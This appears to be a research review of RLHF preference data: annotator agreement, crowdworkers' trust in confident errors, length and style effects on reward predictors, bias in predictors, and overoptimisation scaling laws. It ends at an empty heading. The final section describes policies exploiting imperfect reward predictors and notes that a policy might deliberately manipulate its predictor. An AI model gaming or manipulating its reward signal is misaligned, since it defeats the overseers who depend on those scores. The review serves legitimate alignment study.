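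In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), pairs of annotators judged the same 119 examples. Their agreement was 0.84 on whether an answer was acceptable and 0.72 on which of two answers was better. This gap does not necessarily mean that people judge acceptability more consistently, because the two scores are not directly comparable. The question about which answer was better also allowed ties, with half a point when only one annotator chose a tie. And if 80% of the answers were acceptable, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.68 on the yes/no question.

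### Agreement in the early datasets

Three projects from 2020 to 2022 became models for later work, and all reported raw agreement about which answer was better. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the summary comparisons in the training data. The researchers agreed with each other on 73% of a subset. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Much of their disagreement may therefore have come from one of them missing a detail, although people also tend to defer to each other in discussion.

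*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, reports only about 63% agreement between crowdworkers and the company's researchers, which it calls poor. Anthropic had picked workers for the quality of their conversations with the model and did not filter them on agreement.

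A majority of three labellers agreed with Stiennon's researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. Independent mistakes would produce about that much improvement. If everyone has an 83% chance of picking the better summary, two people agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three agrees with a fourth person 78% of the time. But the arithmetic is the same if everyone has an 83% chance of picking the more thorough-looking summary, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the majority is better at picking the better summary.

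### Whether narrower questions get steadier answers

*Safe RLHF* (2023) provides the most direct test of whether people agree more when they judge qualities separately. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference between two answers. When they judged the qualities separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference may have come from people weighing the two qualities differently.

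Work on harmful content points the same way. *BeaverTails* (2023) first used simple criteria for calling an exchange harmful or harmless, but researchers and annotators disagreed over, for example, whether a harmless answer also had to be correct. Replacing the criteria raised agreement by about 15%. Agreement eventually rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, but the researchers and annotators were also discussing questions almost daily, so the new criteria can't explain the whole increase. OpenAI stopped asking the InstructGPT labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because this took too much guesswork about how people would use the answer. It asked instead about specifics such as violent content or denigrating a protected class.

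The gains in *Safe RLHF* are small compared with the differences between tasks. In *HREF* (2024), four annotators compared each pair of answers, and their agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

The best evidence against the idea is data from the chipmaker Nvidia. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators scored answers from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and on four narrower attributes. The table gives the weighted kappa for each.

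| Attribute | First collection | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 |

People agreed about overall helpfulness as well as they agreed about correctness, and much better than they agreed about the other three scores. Some of this is an artefact, because nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, and kappa tends to be low when scores vary little. The same people also gave all five scores, and helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so raters may have treated them as nearly the same question. Still, raters agreed less about verbosity than about helpfulness, even though verbosity is a much narrower question.

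Agreement is higher in the final column partly because the guidelines improved and the project removed disagreement. For each sample, it kept the three annotations that agreed most out of up to five, then dropped the sample if their helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. In all, it excluded about half of the annotations. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report the effect of filtering alone. For direct comparisons of answers, kappa was 0.489 in the raw data. It rose to 0.843 when they kept the three closest annotations and dropped tasks where even these disagreed widely, and to 0.878 when they also dropped near-ties.

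The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), reports agreement by subject rather than by attribute. Its specialist annotators reached a kappa of 0.897 for code, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for languages other than English. Agreement was barely higher for code than for science or general prompts, even though whether code works is often a matter of fact. But these figures also come after filtering, which would hide most of any difference. Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter labels generally made the predictor trained on them less accurate.

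Detailed guidance doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), Korean annotators had a scoring rubric, a reference answer worth full marks and half an hour of training. On a scale of 1 to 5, two annotators gave the same score only 52.2% of the time and were one point apart another 30.7% of the time. They agreed most about the worst answers and least about the best, so ratings of strong models are probably less consistent.

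A more recent study suggests that a single crowdworker's rating is mostly useful as part of an average. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 workers assessed 900 answers. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.320 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' average was 0.583. When the researchers read cases where o3 and the workers differed, they tended to side with o3.

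### Confident answers and missed errors

None of these figures measures whether the raters were right. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what affects overall scores and whether people can judge narrower criteria accurately.

The first experiment used 900 outputs: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from four models, along with human-written references. One group of crowdworkers scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A different group answered yes or no to ten questions about errors:

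- harmful content
- poor fluency
- acting outside a chatbot's scope
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong formatting
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with the request
- self-contradiction

Using separate groups matters here because asking people to look for specific faults changes what their overall rating measures. Hosking and colleagues also asked the error checkers for an overall score, and it followed the errors more closely than the other group's scores did.

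A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the independent group's score. Six of the ten types had some effect. Refusal lowered the score most, and factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. The four types with no effect were the rarest. Each appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, too rarely to tell whether people care about them. The weight for factual errors may be too low, because it depends on crowdworkers labelling those errors correctly.

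Agreement between the error checkers, measured by Gwet's AC1, was highest for refusal (0.94) and lowest for factual errors (0.64). This complicates the idea that objective questions make better signals, because whether a statement is true is about as objective as a question can be. Hosking and colleagues' explanation is that anybody can see a refusal, while checking facts takes work.

The size of that gap is hard to interpret because AC1 tends to be high for rare errors. Crowdworkers marked only about 2% of outputs as refusals, and two people who each flagged 3% of outputs at random would score 0.94. The refusal labels were still informative, since they predicted a separate group's scores better than any other label did. But the second experiment gives better evidence that people struggle to judge facts.

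Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new outputs, some with hidden instructions to write assertively, cautiously, in simple language or in complex language. Three separate groups judged quality, errors and style. The researchers also checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves, as an estimate of the true error rates. These are the shares of outputs with factual errors:

| Hidden instruction | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
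|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs and the most in the cautious ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The researchers knew what they were testing, so they were not neutral judges. With roughly 60 checked outputs per instruction, the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to only two or three outputs. The crowdworkers' overall shortfall is much too large to explain that way.

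The workers also had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of outputs, and the median worker made over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking both outputs for all types of error.

Rated quality correlated with both assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). The correlations don't show whether confident writing earns higher scores or better answers simply sound more confident. Comparing outputs written under different hidden instructions helps separate these explanations. Outputs written under the assertive instruction got slightly higher quality scores than those written under no instruction, and the cautious ones got the lowest. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which probably accounts for some of the low scores.

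The preference for assertive answers may carry over into trained models, though the evidence is preliminary. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality, but the two models differ in many other ways.

A rater's overall impression of an answer can also affect their judgements of specific qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an output that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly rated it lower than the output it was paired with over 97% of the time. But they also marked such outputs as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Raters seem to find more faults in an answer they dislike, so their judgements on ten yes/no criteria may partly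 reflect the same overall rating.

Crowdworkers share a misplaced trust in confident writing, so adding more of them won't remove the bias. Rewording the question as an explicit criterion didn't remove it either. Giving the check to someone with the time and knowledge to do it would probably help, as would using a program in cases like the train question.

### How much disagreement is taste

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of answers on which annotators clearly disagreed. These made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 before filtering. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

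| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators reflects individual preferences, with style or vague prompts playing a part in over 75% of cases. In a typical case, two annotators preferred different answers to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and neither annotator made a mistake.

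This probably overstates the role of taste. They left out pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences, where random slips are most likely to change the result. They also worked out the causes of disagreement by reading the answers, so they could have missed some factual errors, as Hosking's crowdworkers did. More importantly, a study of disagreement can't find errors that every annotator misses, because those errors produce agreement.

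Even so, much of the disagreement that developers filter out as noise seems to come from people wanting different things. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between a standard reward predictor's scores for two answers was slightly worse than chance at identifying which pairs people had disagreed about, even when the predictor was trained on every annotator's label. Predictors that estimated a spread of scores for each answer did better.

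### Ratings or comparisons

Early work on language models moved away from numerical ratings because labellers applied them inconsistently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an attempt to collect ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, which made it hard to tell who was doing the job well. Scores also drifted during training as labellers got used to the policy's changing output. Comparing answers avoids both problems because it needs no fixed standard.

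Rating answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs can give quite different results. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had some crowdworkers rate answers from 1 to 7 and others compare the same answers in pairs. The ratings and comparisons agreed for only 40.6% of 500 pairs. Given how often each format produced ties, chance alone would produce about 33% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.11.

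That is low, but only 14.2% of pairs were reversals. In most of the other mismatches, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Different people did the two tasks, 13 for each, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. The format may not be the main cause, because when Bansal and colleagues collected ratings for two answers at a time, these disagreed with the ratings of single answers on 58% of pairs.

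The mismatch is much smaller when the same people do both tasks. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators scored two answers and then compared them. After filtering, the difference in scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference. The comparisons did add some detail, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

This evidence doesn't show whether people are more consistent when rating answers or comparing them. Bansal and colleagues found that people's ratings differed by 1.08 points on average and their comparisons matched 62.7% of the time, but these measures can't be compared directly. Which format looks better for training can also depend on how people judge the result. They trained one predictor on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared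 the chosen answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained predictor improved on no selection by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained predictor and 5 for the rating-trained one.

People can give ratings faster than comparisons, at least for short clips of simulated robots. Participants in the study by White and colleagues gave about 14 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons, and the extra speed could make up for each rating being somewhat noisier. The study used two rating levels in its trials with ordinary users, and did not establish whether people's standards stay constant as they tire.

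Developers can also combine the formats, which gives raters something to compare an answer against while keeping the advantages of separate scores. Hosking and colleagues showed raters two outputs together but asked for a separate score for each, because earlier research had found that people agreed most when they gave absolute ratings with several outputs in view. The HelpSteer2 annotators scored both answers to a prompt one after the other.

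## How well reward predictors anticipate judgements they were not trained on

Developers rely on the reward predictor to score answers that nobody has rated. The usual test uses pairs of answers from outside the training data, in which a person, a program or another model has already picked the better one. It counts how often the predictor gives that answer the higher score, which random guessing would do half the time.

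Most of these studies keep the training data fixed and vary the judgements used for testing, so they show which judgements a predictor can anticipate but not which ones make the best training data.

### Fifteen million votes and twelve tests

In the largest such study, *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues trained predictors on StackExchange votes. For each question, they drew two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the asker had accepted the reply) and treated the higher-voted reply as better. They trained versions of the Qwen2.5 language model with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of these pairs, and evaluated each version on 12 test sets during training.

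| Category | Why one answer counts as better | Test sets | Loss as training data grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | The other contains a deliberate factual error, or reads well but is off-topic or incomplete | 3 | Fell steadily at every model size |
| Objective | It matches a known answer or passes a program's check (code, maths, knowledge, following instructions) | 6 | Fell throughout for 72B; fell weakly on some sets and rose on harder ones for 7B; 1.5B failed to generalise |
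| Subjective | A person or GPT-4 preferred it | 3 | Soon levelled off or rose, at every model size |

The three subjective sets come from different judges. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, voted on answers to their own questions. Trained annotators scored the HelpSteer2 answers following detailed guidelines. GPT-4 judged the third set, also with guidelines.

Loss makes the subjective tests look especially bad because it can't reach zero when people disagree. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for one that gives each answer a 50% chance. Loss can fall to zero when there is a verified answer. Loss can also rise while the rankings stay the same. On those 70–30 pairs, a predictor that always scores the popular answer 3 points higher agrees with 70% of people, but its loss is 0.95, worse than the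 0.69 from giving each answer a 50% chance.

Overconfidence of this kind can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also calculated the loss after rescaling the score gaps to fit each subjective test as well as possible, and more training data still didn't lower it.

### Whether style explains the flat results

Wang and colleagues suggest that the subjective tests reward length and formatting, and that a predictor trained on more votes relies on them less. There is good evidence for the second claim. Early in training, the predictor was right on 82% of the StackExchange pairs where voters had preferred the longer reply, but on only 57% of those where they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second kept rising. The predictor quickly learned that longer replies tend to win, then learned the exceptions over the rest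 of training. Larger models also relied less on length than smaller ones, though their predictions still followed length more closely than the votes did.

To test the first half, Wang and colleagues applied style control. They replaced the difference between the two scores with

R = α[r(A) − r(B)] + β · Z

where Z contains the differences between the answers in length and in numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each difference is relative, so a 300-token answer against a 100-token one gives (300 − 100)/(300 + 100) = 0.5 before normalisation. They chose the weights α and β to fit the test's own labels. If Arena users like long answers, the weight on length comes out positive and supplies the bonus that a style-neutral predictor leaves out. The labels still contain the users' taste for length, but the predictor no longer loses marks for not sharing it.

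The correction changed the results a lot for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4, and the change grew with model size and training data. It barely affected HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to HelpSteer2's stricter quality control, which is plausible. Its annotators also scored verbosity separately, which may have helped keep length from influencing their helpfulness scores.

With style control, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the two sets with human judges and slightly worse on the set judged by GPT-4. So larger models seem better at predicting people's preferences once length and formatting are controlled for. But more training votes still brought no improvement, which Wang and colleagues describe as an open question.

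Their explanation does not fit HelpSteer2 well, because style control hardly matters there, yet loss still didn't fall with more data. Random disagreement doesn't explain this well either, since the HelpSteer2 project had filtered much of it out. *WorldPM-72B*, Qwen's page for the released model, offers a broader explanation: a subjective judgement averages many qualities, and a predictor may get better at some while getting worse at others. Consistent with this, loss rose on HelpSteer2's scores for verbosity and complexity. However, loss on its correctness scores behaved much like loss on its helpfulness scores, and annotators had given nearly the same scores for the two. Predictions of what annotators considered correct therefore did not improve as predictions of verified correctness did.

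Another comparison fits the style explanation better. Wang and colleagues used predictors from different stages of training to pick the best of 256 answers, and an AI judge then rated the picks. The picks became shorter as training continued. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, results kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is told only to choose the best output "from a human perspective", the 72B model did best after 0.6 million. But the Arena-Hard judge is also told to write its own answer first and look for mistakes. A more careful judge might agree more with a better predictor for reasons unrelated to length.

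Some of the predictor's apparent errors are the users' errors. One Arena user asked whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. It need not, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The user chose an answer with a supposed proof, while the predictor gave a higher score to the one with a counterexample, which is scored as an error by the predictor. Wang and colleagues picked out only a few cases like this, so it isn't clear how common they are.

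### What the votes taught

The training labels were all overall ratings from forum users, yet a large enough predictor learned from them to recognise correct code and mathematics.

The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues used the vote-trained model as a starting point. They trained two 72B predictors on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons of helpfulness, and only one of the predictors had first been trained on the votes. The table gives their accuracy after style control.

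| Test | Without votes | With votes first |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users' choices | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 70.2% | 75.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| Python programs (MBPP-Plus) | 70.5% | 78.8% |

People's opinions therefore improved the prediction of verified correctness by five to eight points, and the prediction of other people's opinions by only two.

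This is probably because these particular opinions contain a lot of information about correctness. Someone who asks a programming question on StackExchange can run the code before accepting an answer, and many of the voters know the subject. Crowdworkers with a few minutes per answer are much less able to judge correctness, as Hosking and colleagues found.

The source of the votes made a large difference. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a 7B predictor trained on StackExchange scored 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. The topic mattered much less. A predictor trained only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics site scored 83.3%, and it predicted Chatbot Arena users' choices as well as one trained on votes from the whole network (62.9% against 62.8%).

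Wang and colleagues argue that votes which look like noise are mostly genuine preferences, but their experiment doesn't support this. They trained predictors only on pairs where a stronger predictor disagreed with the voters. The predictor trained on the strongest disagreements scored just 15.8% on RewardBench, so reversing its choices would score 84.2%. They reasoned that random disagreements wouldn't produce such a systematic result. But votes cast at random would produce it too, because every selected label is the opposite of the stronger predictor's choice. A predictor trained on those labels learns to make the opposite choices.

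*WorldPM* does not settle the first of the three claims about transfer, because it includes no comparison model trained on 15 million checkable labels. Such a model might have learned correctness faster.

### Writing with the errors taken out

If predictors mostly learn to recognise correctness, they should do badly when both answers are correct. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,800 pairs of texts, two thirds in English and the rest in Chinese, ranging from product manuals to poetry. An automated screen removed texts with serious language errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request. Trained experts then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity and style. The test includes a pair if at least two of three experts agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too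 different.

Four standard predictors, which give a score directly, averaged 52.7% over two languages. The best single result was 81.8%, on the English pairs, from a predictor that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The abstract compares that best result with the standard predictors' average. The three reasoning predictors averaged about 65% over the two languages, and one of them scored 50.3% on Chinese.

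The training data or the underlying model seem more likely to explain the higher scores than reasoning before judging. Two of the reasoning predictors have 7 billion parameters, but one scored 81.8% on English and the other 56.8%. General-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and those that reason at length did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 48.1% on English.

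The 52.7% is also less reliable than it looks. One of the four standard predictors was built for mathematics. Two of the four have the same English average and identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error in the results table. The pairs may also differ in more than taste, because the winning English texts vary about three times as much in length as the losing ones, and the scoring guide puts texts in the wrong language in the same band as merely formulaic ones.

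Even so, standard predictors do much worse here than on RewardBench, where the best exceed 90%. Ying and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly teach predictors to detect objective errors, which fits the evidence for these models. But a small predictor scored 81.8%, which means the experts' preferences had a pattern it could learn. Low scores on a subjective test therefore don't prove that nothing in it is predictable. The experts' agreement on each pair will have made their preferences easier to predict, and only four of them judged the English texts.

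### The ceiling on everyday choices

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, studied ordinary users instead of experts, using 10,794 comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which people made creative or everyday requests that didn't require technical accuracy. Two annotators examined 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in 92% of them.

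Seven reward predictors scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench that mostly tests correctness. The same seven scored between 60.0% and 68.7% on the everyday choices. Two predictors that were 12.8 points apart on RewardBench 2 scored 62.3% and 62.1% on the everyday choices.

The contrast is a little exaggerated because RewardBench 2 has predictors pick the best of several answers, so guessing scores well below 50% and results have more room to spread out. The three best predictors on RewardBench 2 were also the three best on everyday choices. Still, a gain of 25 points on RewardBench 2 corresponded to a gain of only about six on everyday choices.

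Jia and colleagues connect the apparent limit of about 70% with the 70 to 80% rate at which human raters agree. These are different quantities, because a predictor can match individual choices more often than two people agree. Suppose 80% of people would choose answer A on every pair. Two people then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), but a predictor that always picks A matches 80% of individual choices. When two people agree 73% of the time, as they did in some of the early datasets, the highest possible accuracy in predicting one person's choice is between 73% and 84%. The lower figure applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one if opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair.

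A ceiling calculated from a small panel can be misleading because each voter helps form the majority. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, had five people vote on each pair. On average, 74.1% of the panel voted with the majority, and *TASTE* treats this as the accuracy a model would need to match a typical annotator. But five people tossing coins would average 68.75% on the same measure, so 74.1% represents much weaker agreement than it seems to. Agreement was hardly higher on narrower questions, ranging from 72.3% to 76.7% across nine criteria.

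Each conversation in the Arena pairs has only one user's vote, so nobody can work out the highest score a predictor could reach from the votes alone. A score of 68.7% could be close to that limit or well short of it.

### Noise, taste, or no preference at all

A 70–30 split between answers A and B can come from random error, where everyone picks A 70% of the time, or from differing taste, where 70% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. In both cases, a predictor given only the two answers can predict a single vote correctly at most 70% of the time. Information about who was asking, or what that person wanted, could make the predictor right almost every time if the split comes from differing taste, but no extra information can raise the limit if it comes from random error.

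Jia and colleagues argue that users' preferences are a matter of individual taste. They had GPT-4o write criteria that would favour each answer in a pair, then sorted all the criteria into two groups by meaning. The groups were unrelated to which criteria belonged to winning answers. Some users wanted detail, for instance, and others wanted brevity. This is weak evidence against a common preference, since grouping by meaning could easily miss a 65–35 tendency in favour of detail. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the users' choices also gives mixed evidence. Its accuracy rose from 59.5% to 64.6% on new topics but fell from 65.1% to 62.3% on a set with new kinds of criteria.

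When the same small model received the criteria along with the answers, and training in how to use them, it reached about 95%. But GPT-4o, not the users, had written the criteria while looking at the answers that the model then had to choose between, so the model was matching a description to the answer it came from. The result therefore doesn't prove that explicit criteria break the ceiling. The 95% is also an average over five test sets, in four of which the correct answer was the one the user had rejected. The result does show that a small predictor can apply a stated criterion even when it goes against popular taste. This is not easy, as GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 89.3% on new topics when the criteria favoured the answer that the user had rejected.

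Better evidence comes from following individual raters. *PEBS* (2026) notes that a predictor trained on everyone's choices together fits an average rater who may not match any real person, so good overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for individuals. This supports the explanation that raters differ in taste. However, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. Choices they had first marked as "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the study used only the "much better" ones to test models. A person's taste is unlikely to change in three days, so much of the disagreement on close calls is probably noise, though ten people is a small sample.

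*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues for a third possibility, that people sometimes have no preference until they are asked for one on a form, and then construct an answer on the spot. For example, someone may not care which of two acceptable messages to send to a sister about a late train. More information about the person wouldn't help predict such a choice, and averaging over many people would turn their indifference into a small, meaningless preference.

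The present evidence isn't enough to determine how much of the unexplained 30% is due to each of these causes. That would require a study in which many people judged the same everyday pairs, then judged them again some days later.

### How far better labels raise accuracy

Predictors have moved closer to the true ceiling, whatever it is, since the *WorldPM* experiments. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million. People verified a small part, language models labelled more using similar human-verified examples as a guide, and predictors trained on the results helped to filter the rest. The researchers repeatedly looked for pairs like the ones the current predictor got wrong. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

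An 8-billion-parameter predictor trained on this data matched Chatbot Arena users' choices 77.3% of the time, and an experimental version that also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed reached 79.8%. The best earlier open predictors in the comparison, which were much larger, reached 64.2%. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million pairs without curating them did not improve the starting predictor, which is consistent with the flat results in *WorldPM*.

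These gains may not all carry over to other subjective choices. The 77.3% predictor scored 68.7% in the study by Jia and colleagues, which also used Arena votes but left out requests that needed technical accuracy. Part of its advantage on the broader test may therefore come from recognising correct answers. Any overlap between the public training data and the test conversations would also inflate the 77.3% figure.

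Liu and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that varied how people made the training judgements. Their starting predictor averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Predictor's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task, the qualities wanted and a guideline for judging that pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a full protocol for checking | 74.2 |

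This gives some support to explicit criteria, but giving people the means to check answers helped more than telling them what to look for. The annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and predictors trained on these sets before that labelling had already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.7-point gain from guidelines could therefore be mostly chance, but the further 2.1-point gain from the means to check answers probably isn't. Most of the benchmarks test correctness, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of help improves predictions of taste.

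### Social bias in high-scoring predictors

Some value judgements are easy to predict. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested predictors on short stories in which a character either follows or breaks a social norm. Five leading predictors scored the norm-following version higher in 88 to 95% of cases, without being told the norm. No program can check whether an action is considerate, but most people would agree about these stories. How predictable a judgement is may depend more on broad agreement and a clear difference between the answers than on whether the question has a factual answer.

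The same predictors performed very differently on stereotypes. One test offers two continuations of a sentence, both of which fit the context, with one confirming a stereotype and the other contradicting it. An unbiased predictor would favour each about half the time. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first among predictors of its size when it came out, gave the stereotypical continuation the higher score in 51% of all pairs. That looks almost perfectly neutral, but the breakdown by subject doesn't:

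| Subject of the stereotype | Stereotypical continuation scored higher |
|---|---|
| Gender | 64% |
| Profession | 58% |
| Race | 43% |
| Religion | 40% |

The opposite tendencies cancel out in the total. Among 16 dedicated reward predictors, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse.

RewardBench scores did little to predict this. Across 24 models, those with higher scores tended to do better on safety, moral norms and ethics (a rank correlation of 0.80) and to show less favour for stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37, which is in the direction of more stereotyping but not statistically significant. The results on race and religion seem to depend mainly on which base model the developers started from, because the association disappeared within families of related models.

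A predictor's apparent values can also depend on the wording of the prompt. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which scored highest of the five on RewardBench, picked the morally acceptable action in only 39.4% of one set of matched pairs. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to the prompt, the figure rose to 99.6% on the same pairs. The predictor could evidently already distinguish the actions, but the original prompt didn't make clear that it should score them on moral acceptability, and users' prompts rarely do either.

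## How a predictor's errors show up in the model trained on it

A predictor that ranks test pairs well can still damage the policy trained on it. To measure the damage, researchers need to compare predicted scores with true quality many times during training. Asking people to judge quality each time is expensive, so most experiments use another reward model's scores as the measure of true quality.

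### A model in the judge's place

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set the pattern for later experiments. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" judge and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They then trained predictors with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, optimised a policy against each predictor, and scored the results with the gold model.

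The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly the predictor's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and the gain is 1.25. By 25 nats, the gain has fallen to zero. Halving β would double the peak gain. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

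Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute the eventual decline mainly to answers unlike any in the predictor's training data.

Larger predictors led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the predictor's size, so a larger predictor helped mainly by slowing the decline in gold score. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, predictors of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but going over the same comparisons four times brought none.

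A larger policy did not exploit the predictor faster, though Gao and colleagues had expected it to. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between predicted and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its predictor might not follow these curves.

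The reinforcement learning formula also estimates how much fresh comparisons help. If developers retrain the predictor at k evenly spaced points, and α and β stay the same each time, the final gold score rises by βd log k. With β = 0.2 and d = 4, four rounds would add about 1.1 points. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in true quality, as measured by GPT-4's choices, with DPO-type methods. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

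Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one by training predictors on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recording the highest gold score each could reach. For the smallest predictor, their √log M rule, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation, while plain log M explained 99.0%. This result shows that returns diminish quickly but gives little evidence for the square root. The evidence was stronger with larger predictors. The same trend held when simulated noise flipped a third of the labels.

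Under their theory, the policy should also be allowed to drift further as the number of comparisons, M, grows, but only in proportion to log M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would roughly double the allowed drift. The experiments selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, so they don't test this advice in reinforcement learning.

All of these designs leave out errors in the labels themselves. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiments measure only the damage from learning those labels imperfectly. If human raters prefer confident mistakes, their labels will differ from the truth, and these experiments can't measure the effect of that difference. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

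### Equal accuracy, unequal results

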